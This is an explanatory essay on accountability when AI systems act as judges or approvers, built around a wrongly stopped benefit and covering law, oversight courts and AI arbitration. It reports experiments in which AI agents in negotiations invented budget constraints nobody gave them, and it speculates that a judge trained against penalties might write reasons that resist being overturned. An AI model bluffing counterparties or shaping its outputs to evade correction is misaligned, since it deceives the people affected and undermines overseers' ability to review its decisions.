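The woman whose allowance stopped on 3 March because of someone else's wages got her money back in June, but by then she had lost her flat. Suppose the benefits agency had bought the proposer from one company and a software judge from another, and an official signed each day's list of approved stops. At least four parties then contributed to the false approval: the agency, the two companies and the official. Someone owes her an explanation and probably some money, but each of the four can plausibly argue that one of the others is responsible.

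### Explanation, questions and consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor owes a forum an explanation, the forum can question the actor, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. Consequences include fines, dismissal, bad publicity and a veto over the actor's decision.

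A software judge does best on explanation. It can store every record it read and give reasons for each verdict, which a caseworker with 200 files a day can't do. As Posner warned, those reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict, but the same is true of the reasons people give. The bigger difference is that software explains its verdicts only if someone has set it up to do so. Bovens requires the actor to be obliged to explain, so that obligation has to rest on the agency.

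Questioning the model partly works. The tribunal could have the agency rerun the case with the correct date of birth and see whether the verdict changes, whereas nobody can rerun a caseworker's original decision. But the agency would need the same model and instructions it used in March, and even then the answer might vary between runs. If the tribunal merely asked the model in June why it had approved the stop, it would get new text about the old file rather than testimony about the original decision.

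The software doesn't meet the requirement of facing consequences. It owns nothing, so it can't pay the arrears, and nobody can punish it in any ordinary sense. The agency can rewrite its instructions or switch it off, but Bovens treats such measures as control, which is broader than accountability, and any loss from them falls on the agency. Consequences also have much of their effect in advance, because officials who expect a forum to question them adjust what they do. A caseworker who knows that auditors will read her files has a reason to compare dates of birth, whereas a software judge compares them only if its design or instructions lead it to.

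Human judges rarely pay damages for their mistakes either, because they usually have immunity, but the law could withdraw it. The law couldn't make a program pay damages unless it first let the program own property. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity called an "A-corp" as part of a scheme for identifying AI agents and making them liable. It defines an agent as something whose behaviour tends to bring about particular states of affairs, in answer to the objection that penalties work only on beings with fears and desires. If behaving that way is enough, a fine might influence an agent that trades with its own capital. It is harder to see what an AI judge of benefit claims would have to lose, and one trained to avoid penalties for overturned verdicts might learn to write reasons that make its verdicts harder to overturn.

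### Four parties and their excuses

The claimant's simplest case is against the agency, which owed her an allowance and stopped paying it because of wages that weren't hers. The agency could reply that the tax office supplied the record, that the judge, a tested product, approved stopping the payments, and that an official signed the decision. None of this entitles the agency to keep her money. The reply is stronger if she also seeks damages for the flat, because she may then have to prove that the agency was careless, and buying a judge with a low error rate can look careful.

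She could blame the official, arguing that anyone who compared the two dates of birth would have refused to sign. The official could answer that she had two minutes for each file, that her screen showed only a confirmed match, and that her supervisor counted the files she closed.

The developer of the proposer sold a system that matched people by name. It could say that its product only makes recommendations and that it instructs customers in the manual to verify identities before acting. The supplier of the judge sold a product meant to catch this kind of mistake, but it could say that the agency never sent the dates of birth, or that the contract disclosed an error rate of 5 in 1,000 and this error fell within that rate.

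All these replies could be true at once. The developer relied on the judge, the supplier on the agency's data, the agency on the official, and the official on the judge, so a forum that accepted every excuse would end up back at the judge.

Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everyone, hold any member responsible for the whole, or judge each individual by what they contributed. He considers the individual approach the most morally adequate when a forum imposes sanctions. Holding any member responsible for the whole seldom fits, because it treats a statistician who merely processes the data the same as a director who orders wrongdoing.

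Starting with the organisation is best for the claimant, because the tribunal can order the agency to pay without finding out which employee configured the name match. The agency can then pursue its suppliers under contracts it negotiated, which the claimant never saw. But if nothing more happens, taxpayers bear the cost, and the person who decided to match by name may never hear about it. An internal inquiry or an audit office would have to establish who knew what, which takes longer.

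### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that such an inquiry would sometimes find nobody to blame. On his account, we can justly hold someone responsible only if she had enough control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between actions. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator answers for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer does if it doesn't.

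A machine that learns in use changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither its operator nor its manufacturer can predict its behaviour, and neither has the control that responsibility requires. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. Some learning systems learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work and don't show that anyone built them badly. Matthias thought society must either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

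He also considered having a human expert check each result and take responsibility for it. His example was software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He observed that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. The benefits agency has a milder version of this problem, because it bought the judge so that officials wouldn't have to investigate every file.

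*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem.

There is a good case for the first claim at the benefits agency. Nobody could predict which verdict would be wrong, but people chose to use the judge, knew roughly how often it erred and could have added a rule that blocks any stop when the dates of birth differ. Matthias accepts part of this, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without adequate warnings, but he replies that there may have been no safer system to sell. That reply doesn't excuse an agency that could have compared two dates. Confusing people who share a name is a foreseeable mistake, however the software learned to make it.

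The second claim depends on why people want someone held responsible. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of her own. Society then bears the loss through means such as taxes and insurance. The agency could likewise compensate the claimant without finding anyone at fault. But money may not satisfy someone who has lost her home, and an agency that pays without finding out what happened will probably make the same mistake again.

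Matthias later put more weight on power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule". His original problem was that nobody had enough control to be responsible, whereas here people with plenty of control may avoid the consequences. Better predictions wouldn't solve this second problem.

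### The moral crumple zone

A forum can also find someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined accidents in which the public and the press blamed a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

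One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogged filters that set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down for repairs.

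Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that people who concentrated on those mistakes overlooked the designers, managers and regulators who had made them likely.

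The official who signs the agency's daily list is in a similar position. Her name is on the approval and, unlike the software, she can lose her job. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an instinctive temptation to look for a human scapegoat because people can't hold artificial systems responsible for intentions. A signature requirement makes one easy to find. Since most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a plainly dangerous command, the agency should expect tired officials to sign bad stops, and it would be unfair to treat each mistake as a surprising personal failure.

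She would still deserve much of the blame if she had twenty minutes, both dates of birth in front of her and a supervisor who welcomed refusals, but most of it belongs to whoever designed her job if she had only two minutes and no dates. An inquiry should therefore find out what she could see and do before it decides whether she was careless.

### How the law attributes a machine's acts

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law already has most of the tools it needs to close the responsibility gap. They argue that the law has never defined intent solely by what a person was thinking. A court can hold someone to a contract he says he signed as a joke, because it judges his conduct by how it looked to the other side. Courts also convict companies of crimes, though companies have no minds. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for an employee's wrongful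 acts within the scope of the job, even if the employer didn't want or foresee them.

Gervais and Nay would treat an AI system's conduct in the same way, as an agent's conduct, and attribute its effects to the people or firms behind it. For contracts and civil wrongs, someone who gives an agent more discretion normally takes on more of the risk of how it uses that discretion, so the agency couldn't escape responsibility by showing that its judge had decided on its own.

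Gervais and Nay tested how far AI agents depart from their instructions. In fifty trials, agents kept pursuing their assigned goals through a series of failures. In a hundred simulated negotiations over software licences, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had given them. Gervais and Nay conclude that a firm that sends an agent to negotiate can hardly call such bluffing unforeseeable. The negotiations are weaker evidence about a judge that only approves or rejects actions. Independent replication would help, because Claude Code designed and ran the experiments, and made a preliminary evaluation of them, with little human steering.

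A Canadian case shows how responsibility is attributed in practice. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website contradicted this, and the airline refused the refund. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

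The tribunal took Air Canada's argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

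The ruling rebuts the benefits agency's most tempting excuse, but it is a modest precedent. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the lawyer Barry Sookman, treats it as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The tribunal handles small claims, and Moffatt still had to prove that the airline was careless. Because there was only one obvious defendant, the case gives little guidance on how to divide a loss among an agency, an official and two suppliers.

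Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility by what each party controls. Developers shape how a system behaves, deployers choose its setting and safeguards, integrators fit it into a workflow, and users decide whether to rely on it. At the agency, this approach would place most of the responsibility on whoever decided that neither the judge nor the official needed the dates of birth. It wouldn't determine each party's exact share, and a court would still have to hear evidence about who made that decision.

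Criminal law is harder to apply because punishment normally requires a guilty mind. Gervais and Nay suggest looking at the decision to deploy. A manager who knows that a judge often confuses people with the same name, and switches it on without safeguards, may be reckless even if she never intended to harm this claimant. Deliberately not testing the system wouldn't necessarily protect her, since courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Gervais and Nay still want prosecution to be a last resort, and a wrongful stop caused by an honest configuration error wouldn't seem to justify it.

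### Why not make the software a legal person?

Perhaps the judge could be a legal person, as companies are. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes how modern law developed corporate personhood to hold firms accountable, although people still argue about whether fines can adequately punish or deter an entity that can't be imprisoned. A company at least has assets, and its owners and managers have something to lose.

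No AI system yet has legal personhood, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Wyoming and the Marshall Islands recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which run largely on code, but they give legal status to the organisation, not to any autonomous system inside it. Gervais and Nay note that in several US states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The legal person is again the company, not the AI system. If the judge's supplier were such a company and had no money, the claimant could sue it but would have no prospect of being paid.

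Gervais and Nay reject personhood partly for this reason. They worry that it would shift blame away from people who still have real control, and that a system could change into a "different" person. Their alternative works only while someone can trace the system to its principals, and this is difficult when one agent passes work to thousands of others. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a chain of responsibility among many AI agents may have no unique, logical end. But the law can set an end, as it does when it makes an employer pay for an employee's mistake without deciding who first caused it.

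Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether they have an accountable owner, much as medieval English law distinguished dogs from wolves. Dangerous systems would carry a digital "collar" identifying their owner and permissions. For agents that nobody can trace to a human, Weinstock suggests liability modelled on corporations, with insurance pools or compensation funds to pay victims. The benefits judge doesn't need a new legal status because it has an obvious owner, but the claimant does need that owner to admit what it did.

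### Robodebt and Diella

A government can fully control a system and still take years to answer for it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the scheme could spread the annual income evenly across the year and demand repayment of any benefits that then appeared to be overpaid. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and properly claimed benefits for the other six would seem to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. The government automated much of the checking that officials used to do and left recipients to disprove the debts.

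People had chosen the formula and the software didn't learn, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated this way. It later refunded or cancelled debts on a large scale, and a class-action settlement approved in 2021 added 112 million Australian dollars in compensation. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It criticised ministers and senior officials by name and, in a sealed chapter, referred some people for further investigation.

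In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission reported that twelve current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it could not impose penalties on those who had already left. By Bovens's definition, Australia eventually did well on explanation and questioning, and victims received money, but the personal consequences for officials were late and uneven. People who had received false debts in 2016 waited seven years for the royal commission's full account.

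Albania has gone further than most countries in presenting software as an office-holder. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, as a minister in his cabinet. He said that Diella would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and that this would make them free of corruption. The presidential decree, however, made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. The opposition challenged the arrangement as unconstitutional.

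The wording of the decree matters more than the title of minister. Parliament can question a prime minister and remove him, which fits Bovens's model of a superior who answers for everyone below. A company that unfairly lost a tender would still need a public body to sue and a record of how its bid was assessed. Calling the software a minister gives the company neither, and it could encourage officials to describe their own choices as Diella's.

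### Records and the people who read them

A useful decision record lets an outsider reconstruct a verdict without relying on the memory or goodwill of those who made it. The receipts that Kaul and colleagues designed for AgentBound contain the proposed action, the rules and permissions in force, the judgment under each set of rules, the outcome, and the signatures. AgentBound keeps them in a log that people can add to but not secretly alter. The benefits agency would need to record more details, because its judge includes a language model and a person takes part in approval.

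| What the agency should keep | What the tribunal could find out |
|---|---|
| The tax record and benefit file exactly as the judge received them | Whether the judge had both dates of birth |
| The versions of the model, instructions and rules | Whether a rerun uses the system that made the decision |
| The recommendation, the verdict and the reasons given at the time | Where the false match began and whether the judge questioned it |
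| The official's name, what her screen showed and how long the file was open | Whether she had a real chance to notice the mistake |
| Who set the rules and who approved later changes | Which people should explain the design |

Replaying a receipt can show that the agency followed its rules, but not that the wages belonged to the claimant. Kaul and colleagues also assume that nobody has compromised the signing keys and that the system stores each receipt securely. If the agency controls the keys, the log and the only software that can read them, an outside auditor has to take much on trust.

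Even a perfect record doesn't make anyone accountable. Bovens points out that transparency may give a forum the information it needs, but doesn't by itself involve scrutiny by any forum. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2024, told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Journalists and the public could see this advice, but Harvard Magazine reports that it drew only public criticism and that no one had to answer for it in court.

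Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and a tribunal that could demand the airline's evidence and order it to pay. When Air Canada denied the fare Moffatt claimed but offered no other figure, the tribunal inferred that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. It also rejected a defence based on contract terms that Air Canada had never produced. Gervais and Nay recommend similar inferences against defendants that control an AI system but can't reconstruct what it did. Such a rule gives the benefits agency a reason to keep good records, because without it the agency might be better protected if a log were missing.

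The claimant can't use any of this unless she knows that a decision has been made, so the agency should tell her which record it relied on, how to see that record and where to appeal. A log that only the agency's engineers read may help them fix the software, but she still has no explanation from the agency.

### What current liability rules cover

According to a Mondaq article by Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make defendants automatically liable. They can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. If California law applied to the claimant's case, the judge's supplier couldn't defend itself by saying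 that the model decided, but it could still argue that the agency never sent it the dates of birth.

Elsewhere in the United States, claimants mostly rely on older rules about negligence and defective products. Courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so claimants usually had to prove carelessness. Some courts now view AI systems as designed products. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let several claims in the case proceed based on alleged design choices, but did not decide whether the company was liable.

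The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules should help people who can't work out why a model went wrong.

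The directive would be of limited help to the benefits claimant, because it covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as a missing allowance. She might have a claim if losing her flat caused a medically recognised psychological injury, but she would have to link that injury to a defect in the software. She would still have to go to the tribunal and the agency to recover the allowance. Any claim for her other losses from the eviction would depend on national rules about public bodies, which may require her to prove that somebody was careless.

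## How are human judges and regulators kept in check?

Legal systems have long given fallible people the power to make binding decisions. They rely on safeguards that prevent some mistakes and let other people correct the rest, and they rarely penalize a judge for a wrong decision. Courts, arbitrators, regulators and one company's review board combine these safeguards in very different ways, and some of the safeguards would not work if the judge were software.

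### What each safeguard does

When judges publish their reasons, the losing party can check their facts and logic, and everyone else can see whether they treat similar cases alike. But judges don't do this in every case. US federal appeals courts decided 24,318 appeals on their merits in the year to 30 September 2025 and gave no explanation in 1,169 of them, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*. One court, the Eighth Circuit in the Midwest, accounted for 996 of these, more than half of its own decisions. Across all the circuits, about 86% of decisions were "unpublished". The public can usually read these, but they don't bind later courts as precedents, so the judges commit themselves to less.

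A hearing lets the person affected correct the facts before the judge decides. At the benefits agency, a short phone call might have been enough, because the claimant could have said that the date of birth on the tax record wasn't hers. Appeal courts need hearings less, since a lower court has usually established the facts. U.S. Courts' *Table B-10* shows that the federal appeals courts heard oral argument in 23.8% of cases and decided the rest on paper.

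A judge with a stake in a case should step aside, which lawyers call recusal. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), a coal executive had spent about $3 million supporting a candidate for West Virginia's highest court. After winning, the candidate joined a 3–2 majority that threw out a $50 million verdict against the executive's company. The US Supreme Court held that the judge should have recused himself because the risk of bias was too high, and it didn't need to find that he was actually biased.

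In an appeal on the merits, a tribunal decides whether the decision was right, so it can find that the wages belong to another woman and restore the allowance. In judicial review, a court decides whether the agency acted lawfully, meaning that it had the legal power to stop the payment and followed a fair procedure. If it did not, the court usually cancels the decision and sends the case back, and the agency may lawfully reach the same result again.

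Few applications for judicial review reach a full hearing. The UK's official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that immigration judges allowed 38% of the 7,500 appeals they decided between April and June 2026, but let only 14% of about 1,200 judicial review applications proceed to a full hearing. However, a successful judicial review can affect far more cases than a single appeal. The Australian government's concession over one Robodebt debt, for example, undermined every debt it had calculated the same way.

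Appeals usually go to a panel, most often of three judges. If each judge got 10% of cases wrong, independently of the others, a majority would get only 2.8% wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Real judges read the same briefs and often have similar training, so they share some mistakes and the actual gain is smaller. A panel also makes it harder to buy a verdict, since two judges would have to be bribed, and it allows a judge who disagrees to publish a dissent.

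Rules on appointment and removal protect judges from the people they are supposed to check. The US president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them, but only impeachment can remove them, and by 2010 the Senate had removed just eight. Germany gives its constitutional judges a single twelve-year term, so they don't have to worry about reappointment. This independence also means that a bad judge may stay for years, which is one reason appeals are so important.

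### What reversal rates measure

Ordinary courts publish the most detailed figures on how often their decisions are corrected. U.S. Courts' *Table B-5* puts the reversal rate in the federal appeals courts at 7.9% for the year to September 2025, and at 6.2% for appeals against administrative agencies. Both figures count partial reversals as affirmed, so appellants won at least part of their case more often than these rates show. But the appeals court for the District of Columbia reversed the lower court in 153 of 176 criminal appeals, perhaps because of the January 2025 pardons for the attack on the Capitol. Without those cases, the national rate would be about 7.2%.

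The Supreme Court reversed 74.6% of the decisions it reviewed in its 2024 term, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*. The justices choose which cases to hear and tend to pick ones they have doubts about, so this rate doesn't mean that lower courts are usually wrong. The Court heard arguments in only 68 cases in each of the 2023 and 2024 terms, according to Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), which describes the appeals courts as frequently the final arbiters of the law in their regions. A verdict can therefore be final in practice even though a higher court exists.

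UK benefit appeals are closer to the agency's situation. Between April and June 2026, claimants won 60% of the appeals that tribunals cleared at a hearing, and 67% of those about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. But according to *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026), tribunals overturned only 3% of all initial decisions that followed an assessment between 2021 and 2025, so the high success rate at hearings does not mean that officials get most decisions wrong.

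The 67% probably overstates the error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to persist. Many people with good cases give up, so the 3% is probably too low. People must ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal, and only 34% of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal. The 3% also excludes the 19% of appeals in which the department changed its decision before the hearing.

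Suppose the agency's judge decides 10,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Thirty of the 50 people it wronged appeal, as do 20 people whose payments it rightly stopped, and the tribunal decides every appeal correctly. The tribunal then overturns 60% of the decisions it sees, although the judge is wrong only 0.5% of the time. In general, if *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong decisions that people appeal and *b* the share of right ones that they appeal, then

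reversal rate = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

A change in the reversal rate could therefore come from better decisions or just from a harder appeal form. To find the other 20 wronged claimants, the agency would have to audit cases that nobody appealed.

Appeals are also slow. UK benefit appeals that ended in that quarter had taken 37 weeks on average, and the backlog had grown by 63% in a year to 129,000 cases. The claimant who waited from March to June had a much shorter wait than that, and she still lost her flat. An agency that uses software to make more decisions without paying for more tribunal judges will probably add to the backlog.

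### Why judges can't usually be sued

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Forrester v. White* (1988), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor explained why judges are usually immune from claims for damages. A judge constantly disappoints people who care intensely about the outcome. If the losers could sue, judges would have a strong reason to avoid rulings that might provoke a lawsuit, and this timidity would be hard to detect. Litigants also have another remedy, because ordinary court review can correct most judicial mistakes.

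*Judicial Immunity* (1990), an article in the *San Diego Law Review*, says judicial immunity arose in response to the creation of the right of appeal in England. Before that, a litigant who thought a judgment was false had to take it up with the judge who gave it. Immunity helped direct complaints to a higher court instead.

Judicial immunity protects only the work of judging. In *Forrester*, an Illinois judge had dismissed a probation officer, and a jury awarded her $81,818.80 after finding that he had discriminated against her because of her sex. The Supreme Court refused him absolute immunity because hiring and firing staff is administrative work. Nahmod Law (2025) notes that the protection for judging is so broad that it even covers witnesses accused of lying in court. Justice O'Connor acknowledged that judges, who largely created this law, might be more sensitive to the dangers of lawsuits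 against judges than to the same dangers elsewhere.

The argument from appeal fails when nobody can appeal. In 1971, an Indiana judge approved a mother's petition to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to represent the girl, who was told that she was having her appendix out. She learned the truth years later, after she married. In *Stump v Sparkman* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court majority held that the judge was immune despite his informality and any procedural errors. Justice Lewis Powell dissented because the judge had made any appeal impossible, and so had removed the main justification for his immunity. Powell seems right, and his point applies equally to a claimant who never learns that a judge component approved anything.

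An appeal also doesn't justify immunity on its own. In *Cleavinger v. Saxner* (1985), a prison committee had wrongly put two inmates in detention for encouraging a strike. The inmates won their appeals to the warden and a regional director, but only after weeks in detention. The U.S. Supreme Court refused the committee absolute immunity because its members worked for the warden who reviewed their decisions and often had to choose between a colleague's word and an inmate's. The inmates also had no lawyer and no right to cross-examine witnesses. The official who signs the benefits agency's daily list looks more like a member of that committee than a judge.

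Critics think even human judges get too much protection. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Makes Absolutely No Sense* (2012) argues for an exception to judges' immunity from damages, using the case of two judges in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, who took money from people behind private detention centres while their court sent children there. Immunity didn't protect them from prosecution, and both went to prison, but punishing them didn't compensate the children.

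Immunity exists mainly to keep lawsuits from intimidating judges, and software can't be intimidated. Its supplier can be, and might cite *Forrester* to argue that its product performs a judge's function. But *Forrester* distinguishes judging from running a court or writing its rules, and designing a system that will decide thousands of cases is more like those activities than like deciding a dispute. If the agency also made the verdicts final, the supplier could no longer argue that claimants have another remedy.

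### Final by agreement

In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute, usually in a clause they signed before the dispute arose. They choose the procedure and often the arbitrator, and they give up most of their right to appeal. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set an award aside if it was obtained by corruption or fraud, or if the arbitrator was evidently partial, committed serious procedural misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or exceeded the powers the parties granted. A court can't set an award aside for an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law.

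Arbitration is the closest common example of a sovereign judge, and it is acceptable because the parties consent to it. Two construction companies with lawyers may reasonably prefer a quick decision to a perfect one. Consent means much less when an employee or a phone customer clicks "agree" on a contract they can't negotiate. A benefits claimant's consent would mean almost nothing, because the claimant has nowhere else to apply.

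Most arbitration is private, so there are no official reversal rates to compare with those of the courts. Even if courts rarely set awards aside, that would be little evidence of accuracy, because the courts don't check whether the arbitrator was right.

### How far arbitration has admitted AI

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) began offering an "AI arbitrator". The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool that a major arbitration institution had deployed to generate awards. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, the AAA developed it with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

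The software reads both sides' documents and summarises the dispute. The parties check that it has understood them, and it then analyses the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator evaluates the outcome and issues the award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*. Both parties must consent, and KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) says the human who signs the award remains responsible for it. The tool handles only two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents, although the American Arbitration Association's *AAA Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026) said it expected to expand later in the year.

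So despite its name, the AI arbitrator is a proposer, and the human is the judge. As with other approvers, one could test whether the human really decides by planting errors in the AI's proposals. Having the parties check the summary is an improvement on most such systems, because the people who know the facts can correct it before anyone decides.

Arbitrus goes much further. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), who own and sell it, present it in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* as a service that automates arbitration from start to finish. They claim that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000.

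Their evidence for such a claim is thin. They ran Arbitrus on 100 hypothetical disputes, graded the opinions themselves, and found no hallucinations, no incomplete answers and two ungrounded sources. These are useful checks on the quality of a written opinion, but an opinion that cites only real cases can still favour the wrong side. The price comparison also depends on the dispute. They estimate that an efficient human arbitrator might charge about 10,500 dollars for a case worth up to 75,000, so the flat fee would save very little. In a footnote, they suggest that Arbitrus could handle such a case for about half the human's price, which doesn't match the flat fee.

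Kieffaber had earlier imagined a system in which people could ask in advance whether an action was legal and get the same answer the judge would later give. Gandall and colleagues left this feature out of Arbitrus because letting one party consult the arbitrator privately beforehand might count as partiality under the Federal Arbitration Act. They say the question is unresolved. They also expect private AI arbitration to gradually replace much of the public court system, which would extend a procedure based on consent to many people who had little choice.

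Karin Schwartz, a California judge, has proposed a more cautious design for courts. *The agentic referee* (Schwartz, 2026) begins with the wait for hearings, which was more than four months in her former department. If both sides consented, an AI system would propose a ruling in a dispute over which documents they must hand over. Either side could object to any part, and a judge would decide the contested points independently. In a dispute over a hundred requests, the judge might then have to decide only a handful.

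This uses human attention better than asking someone to approve every draft, because the people looking for errors have a reason to find them. But a judge may not look closely at a ruling that nobody contests, and Schwartz concedes that California's rules on verifying AI output may not allow this. She would exclude the most severe sanctions. She would also exclude any case in which one side has no lawyer or is clearly outmatched, which rules out most benefits claimants.

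### A regulator that approves before use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. Like Liu's LERA, it blocks by default, and the company has to prove in trials that the drug is safe and effective. If new evidence appears after approval, the FDA can add warnings or withdraw the drug.

The FDA is blamed far more for approving a dangerous drug than for blocking a good one, so a sensible official there will be too cautious. People harmed by an approved drug can be identified and can sue, whereas patients denied a good drug die of diseases they already had, and their families may never know that a treatment existed. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals but, as far as he could find, had never investigated a failure to approve a drug.

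The imbalance isn't inevitable. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists organised people waiting for treatment and demonstrated outside the FDA, which adopted a faster route to approval in 1992. Under this "accelerated approval", a company can sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence if it then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. That made it more important to withdraw drugs that turn out not to work, which can be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. A larger trial found in 2019 that it didn't work, but the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until April 2023.

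An agency could apply this approach by testing a software judge before use and setting in advance the error rate at which it will switch the judge off. The agency should expect the supplier and its own managers to resist withdrawing the judge once it is in use.

### A court that hears one side

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may secretly monitor suspected spies and terrorists. Normally only the government appears, because telling the target would defeat the purpose. Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court rejected only 21 applications in roughly its first 40 years, then denied 26 in full in 2017.

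The latest official figures show how much depends on what one counts. In its report for 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counts 250 final applications that sought electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them and modified only eight. The federal courts' administrators count proposed applications, which the government usually submits a week earlier, and include physical searches:

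| Outcome of proposed applications, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Granted unchanged | 157 |
| Modified | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 |
| Denied in full | 3 |
| Total | 257 |

By the first count, the court changed about 3% of the applications, and by the second it changed or refused 39%. The Justice Department attributes the difference to a "robust interaction" in which the government revises or withdraws requests after hearing the court's concerns. Part of the apparent jump in 2017 may come from comparing figures from the two counts. The second count is better evidence of whether the judges examine the files, and it weakens the charge that they are a rubber stamp. But a modification can be trivial, and neither count shows how many applications deserved approval.

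The lack of an opposing party is a bigger problem than the approval rate, because even an attentive judge can't weigh a fact that the only party present has left out. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four.

Congress partly addressed this in 2015 by encouraging the court to appoint outside advisers in important cases. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* must disclose how many the court appoints. A software judge that reads only the file the proposer prepared has the same weakness, but the agency has no need for secrecy and can ask the claimant.

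### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. The Board began taking cases in 2020. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond to the Board's policy advice, but it doesn't have to follow it.

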